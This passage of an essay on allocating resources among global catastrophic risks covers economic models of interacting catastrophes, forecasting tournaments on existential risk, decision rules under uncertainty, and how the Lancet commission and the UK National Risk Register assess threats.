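The rule can produce strange results. Suppose averting catastrophe 1 costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, so K is 0.5 and B is 1. Averting catastrophes 2 and 3 costs a fifth of consumption each and is worth three-eighths each, so K is 0.25 and B is 0.6 for each.

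| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 2 only, or 3 only | 1.28 |
| 1 only | 1.33 |
| 1 and either of the others | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

A government that began with the best single project would choose catastrophe 1. It would then add one of the others, find that adding the last made things worse, and stop at 1.39. It would never reach the best combination, which leaves out the project it started with. In general, no short cut always works, so one has to compare every combination, of which there are 128 for seven catastrophes.

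Some simpler guidance does follow from the model. A project that costs more than people would pay for it on its own is never worth doing. Otherwise, it is worth adding a project to those already chosen only if

B/K > 1 + the sum of the Bs already chosen

This hurdle is low when the other projects achieve little, and it rises as they achieve more. Enough small catastrophes can also raise it. If society faces many identical threats, and averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%, it should avert 17 of them and accept the rest.

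The method can also handle programmes that only make a catastrophe less likely, and programmes that work against several catastrophes at once. For example, if the same inspections would stop both nuclear and biological terrorism, one can treat the two as a single catastrophe that is more frequent than either.

### How much does this matter in practice?

Martin and Pindyck tried their rule on seven catastrophes, using figures they call rough and partly speculative. They assumed that a "mega-virus" would strike once every fifty years on average and that preventing such viruses would cost 2% of consumption. They assumed that a climate catastrophe would be five times rarer and that prevention would cost 4%. The other five were nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes.

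All seven passed the ordinary test. But with the attitude to losses used above, society should avert only five, leaving out climate and earthquakes. If losses hurt people much more as they get poorer, society should avert the virus, the climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods, and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate is now included because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and severe losses count for more when people are more averse to losses.

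Using their figures, a government that ignored the interaction between projects and averted every risk that passes the ordinary test would lose about 1% of consumption in the first case, compared with averting only the best five of the seven. In the second case, it would lose about 2% compared with averting only the best four. These are large sums for a whole economy, but doing nothing would be far worse, equivalent to losing more than 20% of consumption in the first case. The interaction makes more difference to the last projects on the list than to the first.

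Averting all seven of Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes would take about 16% of consumption, but actual proposals are often much cheaper. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley describe a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, a little over 0.1% of the country's output.

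Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefits are more than five times the costs, or more than twenty times on less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate. If society had already averted all seven catastrophes, the hurdle for another project would be about 1.5 with the milder attitude to losses and 5.4 with the stronger one. The two kinds of ratio are not exactly comparable, but a project whose benefits are twenty times its costs would pass easily. Judging catastrophes one at a time is a mistake mainly when the benefits are only slightly larger than the costs.

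### Why the two models disagree

Solving one risk makes solving the others more valuable in the simple model of extinction, but less valuable in Martin and Pindyck's model. Suppose there are two threats, and each has a 50% chance of killing everyone in the first model and is certain to halve consumption in the second.

| | Neither averted | One averted | Both averted | Gain from the first | Gain from the second |
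|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 25% | 50% | 100% | 25 points | 50 points |
| Consumption | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Welfare from consumption (−1/C) | −4 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows contain the same figures, so multiplying one threat by another doesn't explain why the models' results differ. They differ because doubling the chance of survival is twice as good, while doubling consumption is less than twice as good. Averting one threat is therefore pointless if another is going to kill everyone, but especially important if another is going to leave everyone poor, because poor people have the least to spare.

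Martin and Pindyck's result therefore depends on how quickly losses become more painful. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 2 in the example and usually between 2 and 5 in research on finance and macroeconomics. If it is 1, averting one catastrophe doesn't affect the case for averting another, and the ordinary test works. If it is below 1, the effect of background threats reverses, and the presence of one catastrophe makes averting another less valuable.

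The result also depends on some people surviving. With a risk aversion above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything would count as infinitely bad in the model. Martin and Pindyck therefore have to rule out distributions in which extreme losses are too likely. This makes their model suitable for many global catastrophes but not for extinction. The extinction model, by contrast, assigns no value to preventing a disaster that leaves billions of people alive but miserable.

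A pandemic programme would prevent outbreaks that kill some people and impoverish others, and it might also remove a small chance of human extinction. The benefit from preventing outbreaks is smaller if the government has already prevented a nuclear war that would have wrecked the economy, but the benefit from preventing extinction is larger if the same effort has made extinction from war less likely. For a donor with $10 million, neither effect changes the ranking of projects unless two are almost equally good.

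Deaths are harder to fit into a model about consumption. In their 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck converted them into lost consumption using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to slightly lower their own risk of dying. If that value is six times a person's lifetime consumption, averting the death of 1% of the population is worth at least as much as averting a 5% fall in consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* attributes the difference to the fact that a fall in consumption is a small loss for everyone, whereas those who die lose everything.

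In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) estimate that people would be willing to give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Part of that willingness comes from the risk of severe economic contractions. In the 2019 version, they also found the reverse, that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay significantly more to protect their consumption. So each threat makes averting the other more valuable, as in the earlier model. But a value based on what people will pay for their own safety leaves out what later generations would lose through extinction.

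## Choosing when the probabilities are unreliable

The rules for dividing a budget start from probability estimates, such as 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. If one of those estimates is ten times too high, a donor who applies the rules perfectly may still give her $10 million to the wrong risk. She can correct for some kinds of error in advance, but for the rest she needs a way of choosing that works tolerably well even if her estimates are wrong.

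### How far the estimates diverge

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them after discussion in teams. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

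In the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

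The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar sets the superforecasters' medians beside Ord's estimates:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe within a century (Ord) |
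|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 17% |

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Ord counts permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that should, if anything, raise his estimate for nuclear war relative to pandemics. If the donor divided money between these two risks in proportion to their size, pandemics would get 97% on Ord's figures and 12% on the superforecasters'.

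Which risk ranks higher also depends on whether her goal is to prevent catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their extinction figures for AI, nuclear war and pathogens add up to less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians need not add up, and participants estimated the total separately, but the gap leaves room for substantial risk from threats that were not on the list.

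*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The paper attributes this to people looking for evidence to support what they already believed, particularly about dates so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

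The format may also have been at fault. Some participants complained in comments on the institute's announcement that they had to argue in written threads and often waited more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is a reason not to expect experts to agree soon, though it doesn't prove that better discussion would fail.

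Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain most of the disagreement either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

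The donor can't settle the dispute about long-run risk by comparing the two groups' short-run records. They were about equally accurate overall on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and were too optimistic about climate technology. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' surprise about AI is some reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

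The form of a question can also change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute said that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by the format, though nobody had tested this.

Newer forecasts have not converged. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Only about 10% of those invited replied. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers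 answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The experts' answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI can match the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2% chance if AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the first case and about 30% in the second.

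Some figures look far more alarming because they include much smaller disasters. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judges 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can exceed that. By comparison, 10% of humanity is about 800 million people.

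When estimates of the same probability differ this much, the higher ones have more influence on the average. If the donor thinks the AI experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right about extinction from AI, her own estimate should be about 1.7%. That is more than four times the superforecasters' figure but a little under 60% of the experts'. A donor who doubts the risk therefore has to be very confident in the superforecasters' figure before she can ignore the experts'.

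### When the argument might be wrong

Some estimates come from calculations rather than opinion. Suppose a report on a physics experiment concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

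P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million. The total chance of disaster is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

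The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. If each has a 99% chance of being good enough, given that the earlier parts are, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 3%. Even a simple slip can matter, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

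Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. Any argument might be flawed, but a second one still helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total estimated risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Two reports that rely on the same theory lower the estimate much less.

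This correction matters more for deciding whether a risk is negligible than for ranking the large risks. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million over a century. If we use the same two figures to allow for a flaw, the estimate doubles to about two in a million, which is still 50,000 times smaller than his figure for AI.

The correction often lowers a high estimate. Suppose a donor thinks the argument behind a 10% risk from AI has an even chance of being sound, and that the risk would be 1% if it were not. Her own estimate should be 5.5%. The hard part is choosing the 1%, because she has to estimate how dangerous AI would be if the best argument about its dangers were wrong.

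### The optimiser's curse

A donor who compares many projects will also tend to pick one that she has overestimated. If ten projects would each avert one unit of risk, and her estimates are typically wrong by half a unit in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 1.8 units on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but she has chosen the one with the largest upward error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

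The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would expect of a typical project before seeing any details, known as the prior. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is

adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average)

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

where the spread is how much projects typically differ from one another and the error is how far the estimate is typically wrong. An estimate with a large error moves most of the way back to the average.

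Take a well-tested project and a speculative one, when the average project averts one unit:

| Project | Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted if the spread is 1 | Adjusted if the spread is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Speculative | 10 | 5 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

If projects are fairly similar in value, the speculative one loses its lead and ends up half as good as the other, but it is still the better choice if they differ a lot. A donor's choice therefore depends on how much better than average she thinks the best projects can be, and the adjustment alone doesn't show that she should avoid speculative risks.

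Projects against existential risk may differ in value by factors of ten, in which case the same formula applies to the logarithms of the estimates. Suppose an adviser claims that a project is 1,000 times as good as a typical one. If the error in the estimate and the spread among projects are both about a factor of ten, the adjusted figure is about 32, and the project would still be better than almost anything else on offer. A donor should also check whether the adviser has already made this adjustment, because making it twice would undervalue the project.

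### Different rules for the same choice

After these corrections, a donor may still find two very different views of the world plausible and have no way to tell which is right. For example, a donor can divide her budget between risks A and B in any proportion. She gives 60% credence to hypothesis 1, under which A is the better choice, and 40% to hypothesis 2, under which B is. The example assumes no diminishing returns, so every dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the last.

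| Allocation | Points of risk averted under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 | Expected value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| Half on each | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.9 |
| All on B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.8 |

If she maximizes expected value, she weights each result by its probability and puts everything into A. The main justification is that a point of risk averted is worth the same under either hypothesis, and A averts more points on average. The main objection is that this treats the 60% as if she had measured it. She would give everything to A at 51% and everything to B at 49%, although she could hardly tell those probabilities apart.

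Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the allocation with the smallest worst-case regret, and she can apply it without probabilities. Regret is the gap between what an allocation achieves and what the best one would have achieved under the same hypothesis. If she puts everything on A and hypothesis 2 is true, she averts 0.2 points instead of 2, a regret of 1.8. Splitting the budget limits her regret to 0.9 whichever hypothesis is true. The rule is attractive when the probabilities are little better than guesses.

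But the rule would recommend the same split if she were 95% sure of hypothesis 1. Spending everything on A would then avert 1.91 points on average, compared with 1.10 for the split, so she would give up a lot to guard against something she thinks very unlikely. Regret can also depend on projects she would never fund. Suppose she is offered a project that needs the entire budget and would avert nothing under hypothesis 1 but 3.5 points under hypothesis 2. The offer raises the best result available under hypothesis 2, which is what regret is measured against, so under the rule she should decline it and move from an even split to about 92% on B. It is hard to see why an offer she declines should change how she divides the budget between A and B.

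Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, is a method for finding plans that do well enough under a wide range of assumptions and then identifying the conditions that would make them fail. If "well enough" means averting at least one point under either hypothesis, she should give A between 44% and 56% of the budget. She can then use her 60% probability to choose within that range, where 56% does best, averting 1.12 points on average. The method is useful when people disagree about probabilities, because they can often still agree that a plan is acceptable. Its weakness is that the result depends on a standard somebody has to set. If half a point is enough, she can put 83% on A and avert 1.22 points on average.

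All these rules also depend on the donor's list of hypotheses, and none of them will correct the omission if the true hypothesis is missing.

### Paying to learn more

If the donor could find out which hypothesis was true before giving, she would always choose correctly and avert 2 points instead of 1.28. She could therefore spend up to $3.6 million, or 36% of her budget, on finding out, because the remaining 64% would still avert 1.28 points.

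Real research is never that reliable. A study that identified the right hypothesis 80% of the time would raise the average to 1.64 points before subtracting its cost, so it would be worth up to about 22% of the budget. A study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because no result would give her a reason to prefer B to A.

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks what share of resources should go to better estimates rather than direct work, and suggests that when nobody knows which risk is more tractable, a substantial share might go to making risks more tractable. The example gives a rough rule that research is worth funding if it has a fair chance of changing where the money goes and enough money will be allocated based on the result.

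By that test, another attempt to make forecasters agree about the end of the century looks unpromising, and agreement might not change how they would spend money. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of the danger differed eightfold. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. Learning what particular projects achieve would probably be more useful for the next grant, because results vary between projects and a donor can measure them within a few years.

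### Reasons to diversify

Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to divide money, and they apply even if every probability is known exactly. But the return curves show that a donor who is small compared with the field can usually ignore diminishing returns. The other common reasons are about uncertainty, and not all of them support a split.

Risk aversion means preferring a safer prospect to a slightly better gamble. It leads investors to diversify, but if only survival counts, a donor should make survival as likely as possible. By the donor's own figures in the example, putting everything into A raises humanity's chance of survival by 1.28 points, while an even split raises it by 1.10, or 0.18 points less.

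Splitting her money between A and B makes a donor more confident that her own money made a difference. If she valued her contribution by the square root of the points of risk it averted, she would put about 74% on A and the rest on B. Wanting that confidence may be understandable, but it concerns her own record, and acting on it would leave the people she wants to protect less safe. Risk aversion is easier to justify when she also cares about catastrophes that humanity would survive, since the worst of these may be much more than twice as bad as one that kills half as many people.

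Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on a bag they know is half red balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. In the example, it means judging each allocation by its lowest expected value across all reasonable credences. If hypothesis 1 could be anywhere from 40% to 80% likely, putting everything on A might be worth as little as 0.92, so the even split is better. If the range runs from 55% to 65%, putting everything on A is better throughout, so she has no reason to hedge. This rule lets her decide without pretending to know the exact odds, but it makes her decision depend entirely on the least favourable odds in her range.

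Ambiguity aversion can favour concentration when the unknown is how failures are connected. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, consider a planner with enough money either to protect two of three buildings completely from an earthquake or to give all three a two-thirds chance of surviving. One building collapses on average either way, and if she protects two completely, exactly one collapses. If she spreads the money, the number of collapses depends on how the failures are connected, which she doesn't know. The three buildings might always fail together, with a one in three chance of losing them all, or they might never all fail together.

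Blanchet and colleagues prove that dividing protection more evenly makes the total loss more ambiguous when each extra unit of protection is worth at least as much as the last. Planners who dislike ambiguity therefore have a reason to concentrate, even though most people would find an even division fairer. In the donor's example, by contrast, spreading removes the uncertainty because one project does well exactly when the other does badly.

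The result concerns losses that add up across buildings or people, so it should be applied with care to existential catastrophes, where a single one is enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Suppose A and B each pose a 10% risk and the world can remove ten percentage points in total. If it eliminates A, the remaining risk is 10%. If it halves both, the remaining risk is 10% when the two never strike in the same future, 9.75% when they are independent, and 5% when they always coincide. Spreading effort still leaves the risk more ambiguous, but in this example the risk is never higher than under concentration and in most cases is lower. That depends on the two risks being equally large and equally easy to reduce, which real risks seldom are.

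Moral uncertainty is doubt about what matters, such as how much weight to give future generations against people alive now. In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published two tools for choosing under uncertainty as part of its *CRAFT Sequence*. The Portfolio Builder divides a budget between causes according to the user's attitude to risk and assumptions about costs and returns. In the Moral Parliament Tool, imaginary delegates represent moral views in proportion to the user's confidence in each, and the user chooses how the delegates reach a decision.

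The procedure a donor uses to weigh moral views can matter as much as her credence in each. Suppose she is 60% convinced that only extinction matters and 40% convinced that she should help people alive today. If each view controls a share of her budget equal to her credence in it, she will split the money 60 to 40. If she instead multiplies what is at stake under each view by her credence in it, the view that counts trillions of future lives may take the whole budget, even if she gives it very little credence. Splitting the budget prevents this and seems fair to both views. But we owe fairness to people, and it is less clear that a donor owes it to theories she partly believes.

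Option value is the strongest of these reasons for a donor who will give more than once. Suppose she has two equal budgets and will learn which hypothesis is true after spending the first. If she spends all of the first budget on A, the small group working on B breaks up, and her second budget achieves only half as much there. She then averts 2.88 points on average over both rounds. If she instead spends 10% of the first budget on keeping the group together, she averts 3.24, because she loses less than 0.04 points in the first round and gains 0.4 in the second. This argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, and it usually supports a small grant to keep a field alive rather than an even split.

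### Is broad work more robust?

Splitting effort between two targeted projects can be as steady as broad work and do more good. In the example, suppose a broad project averts 0.8 points under either hypothesis. Putting half the effort on A and half on B averts 1.1 points under either hypothesis. Supporters of broad work often say it is the safer choice because it helps whichever threat turns out to be real. Here it is safer than putting everything on A, which might avert only 0.2 points, but it is no safer than the split.

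The 0.8-point reduction is also unlikely to be certain. A project that prepares for several threats may still fail, and some broad work could make things worse, as when economic growth brings dangerous technologies sooner. If the project has a 75% chance of averting 1.2 points of risk and a 25% chance of adding 0.4, the average reduction is still 0.8, but its worst result is now below that of every allocation in the table. Broad work also tends to act through long chains of events that nobody can measure well, so estimates of its effects have large errors and need more shrinking than estimates for a project with a clear record.

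The case for broad work improves if the donor adds a third hypothesis, that the real danger is something nobody has foreseen and neither A nor B would help. If the broad project reliably averts 0.8 points under that hypothesis too, it becomes the best choice for someone who cares only about the worst case. Someone minimising regret would still divide her money between A and B, because her largest possible regret is 0.9 points with the split and 1.2 with the broad project. If the donor gives the third hypothesis a 10% probability and divides the rest as before, A still has the highest expected value, at 1.15 points.

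The black swan argument therefore requires both a strong aversion to the worst case and good evidence that the project works against surprises. Some projects may have such evidence. For example, if a country has already fed its people through several unrelated disasters, that is some evidence that its food system can withstand an unexpected one. But there is not yet good evidence that a programme to make voters wiser achieves that, let alone that wiser voters would lower the risk.

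## How public bodies and funders choose

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of the gravest threats to human health this century. The British government keeps a register of emergencies that could strike the country. RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six global catastrophic risks for the US government in 2024. The three exercises differ in what they assess, what they measure, and how they handle uncertain odds and connected risks.

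| | Lancet commission | UK National Risk Register | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | 17 named threats | Named emergencies, each as one bad scenario | Six named hazards |
| Measure | Years of healthy life that policy could save by 2100 | Likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5 | Likelihood, deaths and wider disruption, with no single score |
| Uncertainty | Best and worst scenarios, plus forecasters' odds of extinction | Broad bands | Comments on the evidence for each hazard |
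| Interaction | Calculated one by one, discussed together | Mostly separate scenarios, plus plans for shared consequences | Described in words |

All three start from named threats, yet much of what people do with the results is broad work.

### From hundreds of threats to seventeen

IHME, the American health-statistics institute whose director co-chairs the commission, published the commission's first list of topics in December 2022 (IHME, 2022). The list included pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body weight and drug-resistant infections, with room for others that might emerge, but it did not mention AI. Less than four years later, the commission thought that only two threats could kill everyone: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI.

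The commissioners considered hundreds of candidates, according to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*. Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) explains that they chose by the size of the expected harm, whether there was enough data to model it, and whether governments could do something practical about it. The final list includes naturally occurring pandemics, conventional war and climate change, but also smoking, obesity, high blood pressure and low educational attainment.

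To compare threats, the commission used the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes measuring the expected DALYs between 2025 and 2100 that are "amenable" to policy. For each threat, this is the difference in DALYs between plausible worst and best scenarios. For climate change, the difference between 4.4°C and 1.8°C of warming was 1.89 billion DALYs.

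The commission's threshold for a major catastrophic threat was a billion lost years of healthy life, roughly twice the 500 million or so lost to Covid. The largest figure Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* is 23.1 billion years, for obesity. Malicious AI came to 10.4 billion years, and nuclear conflict to 9.35 billion years and 133 million deaths. The nuclear figures already allow for the chance that no conflict happens. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, for example, preventing 133 million expected deaths means lowering the chance of such a war by about 2.7 percentage points.

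The AI figure is much less secure than the one for obesity. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that the commission took its odds of extinction from the 2022 forecasting tournament (0.4% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts). Suppose eight billion people would each lose 50 healthy years, or 400 billion years in all. A 0.4% chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 1.6 billion years, barely above the threshold, and a 3% chance is an expected loss of 12 billion, about half as much as obesity. The tournament's forecasts also covered any extinction caused by AI, including by a system that escapes human control, while the commission's threat is people using AI maliciously. If the commission applied the tournament's odds unchanged, it overstated the threat it named.

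### Extinction and the refusal to rank

A total that stops in 2100 includes the people who would die in an extinction but not those who would have lived later. By that total, obesity is more than twice as serious as malicious AI. The commission avoided this conclusion by arranging threats in a pyramid, with the two that could cause extinction at the top, the fifteen other major threats below them, and the wider causes of ill health at the bottom.

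This is a reasonable way to keep extinction from being overlooked in the calculations. But it doesn't let a health minister compare spending in the top tier with spending in the second. To do that, she would need to decide how much extinction matters beyond the deaths it causes this century, which is a moral question she can't answer with a health model.

The commission also declined to rank the threats. According to an editorial in *The Lancet*, quoted in CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, its purpose is to encourage action at every level of government. There are good reasons not to rely on a ranking based on the published figures. The figures for AI are theoretical, since no malicious AI event has yet done harm on a global scale, while those for obesity come from extensive records. The burdens also overlap. If someone who smokes, is overweight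 and has high blood pressure dies of a heart attack, the same death can count towards all three, so adding up the 17 totals would count some losses several times.

The donor with $10 million could not decide where to give from a ranking by total burden. The gap between the worst and best scenarios shows how much there is to gain if everything goes right, but not what the next dollar would achieve. Part of the gap may also close without her, because the worst scenario is worse than what most people expect. If her money could close one millionth of the gap for AI, it would save 10,400 healthy years at about $960 each. Closing the same fraction of the gap for obesity would save 23,100 years at about $430 each. AI would be the better choice if her money could close more than 2.2 times as large a fraction of the gap for AI as of the gap for obesity, but the commission's totals don't show whether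 it could.

### What a solvability filter leaves out

The global health review described in Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* listed a threat only if measures to reduce it already existed. In the article, the commissioner Ibrahim Abubakar explains that the aim was to show policymakers where intervention could bring real benefits, not just to alarm them. This rule makes sense for a minister with a budget to spend this year.

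A yes-or-no test gives no weight to a threat with no known remedy, but the remedy may be unknown because nobody has looked for one. Research on that threat might then be worth more than research anywhere else. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty supports this, since a problem that looks a hundred times harder than another can still be half as tractable. The commission itself recommends much more spending on innovation where present tools are inadequate, and that includes threats without a remedy.

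The best-known omissions, asteroids and supervolcanoes, had a different cause. The commission left them out because they are so unlikely this century. If, as assumed earlier, an asteroid impact has a one-in-6,000 chance of happening and would kill a billion people, the expected loss over a century is about 8 million healthy years, less than 1% of the commission's threshold. Yet the asteroid survey was a bargain, which shows that a threat far too small for the list can still offer one of the cheapest ways to save lives. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes another recent exercise, which examined five major threats, including biodiversity loss and the military use of AI. It mentions near-Earth asteroids among the dangers.

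Mirror life is a more worrying omission. The term refers to organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists might one day make them, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* and Dockrill both report that the commission thought mirror life too early to include, because nobody has made such an organism or can quantify the danger. But prevention is easiest at this stage, since a ban only has to stop people from starting. The commission used forecasters' opinions for AI, where it also had no record of past disasters, and it could have asked them about mirror life.

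Engineered pandemics also fit the list awkwardly. Its pandemic entry covers only natural ones, and the list includes engineered germs as something malicious users of AI might make. An engineered germ that a terrorist made without AI, or that a laboratory released by accident, seems to belong in neither category.

A threat that nobody has imagined yet could not pass any of the three tests, but the commission's recommendations still offer some protection from such threats. The commission wants governments to fund health systems that are ready for emergencies and to create a permanent monitor of new dangers. It also names trust, cooperative leadership and resilient food systems among the things that determine how well a society copes. Although the commissioners assessed threats one at a time, they recommended mostly broad work.

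The commission's co-chair, Christopher Murray, says the threats are interconnected and "must be addressed together, not in isolation". But the commission calculated each total separately, so a government can't use the totals to work out, for instance, how much less damage a pandemic would do in a country with less obesity, or whether better schools would make war less likely. In the education figure, better schooling lowers the burden partly by improving people's health and partly by slowing population growth, which leaves fewer people to fall ill. A donor who wants humanity to survive would not count slower population growth as removing a threat.

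### Scenarios and shared consequences in Britain

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, described 89 risks. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They estimate likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural disasters, and over the next two for deliberate attacks. Impact combines deaths and injuries with damage to the economy, essential services, the environment and security.

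A likelihood score of 4 means anything from 5% to 25%, and the top score for deaths covers any number above 1,000. The register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, therefore gets the same score for deaths as a disaster that kills 2,000 people. This hardly matters to a local emergency planner, who would be overwhelmed by either event, but the score leaves out most of what someone dividing a national budget needs to know.

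The scale is no better at the other end, where the lowest band covers everything below 0.2% in five years. If Ord's 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.005% in five years, and a risk forty times as large would be on the edge of the same band. Even his one-in-six figure for all existential risks together comes to about 0.9% in five years, which would score 2.

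Slow-moving problems fit a five-year scenario badly, so the government handles them separately as chronic risks. It placed AI among these in 2023 and published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks in 2025. This lets officials consider gradual harm of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, but gives them no common score for comparing AI with a pandemic or a power cut.

Planners also prepare for consequences common to many of the 89 scenarios, such as large numbers of casualties, people having to leave their homes, or a long power cut. The same evacuation plan can work after a flood or a chemical leak, and it might work after something nobody had foreseen. Although this work is broad, the named scenarios help planners judge how large the preparations must be.

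The method failed badly in its most important test so far, the Covid-19 pandemic. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in 2024, found that Britain had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic. Officials had assumed the disease would spread, so they concentrated on coping with its effects and thought too little about stopping it. Planning for consequences can encourage that mistake, since officials can plan for full mortuaries without considering how to prevent the deaths. The inquiry recommended that the government rely less on single worst-case scenarios, consider a wider range of scenarios, give more attention to prevention, and analyse how emergencies might make each other worse.

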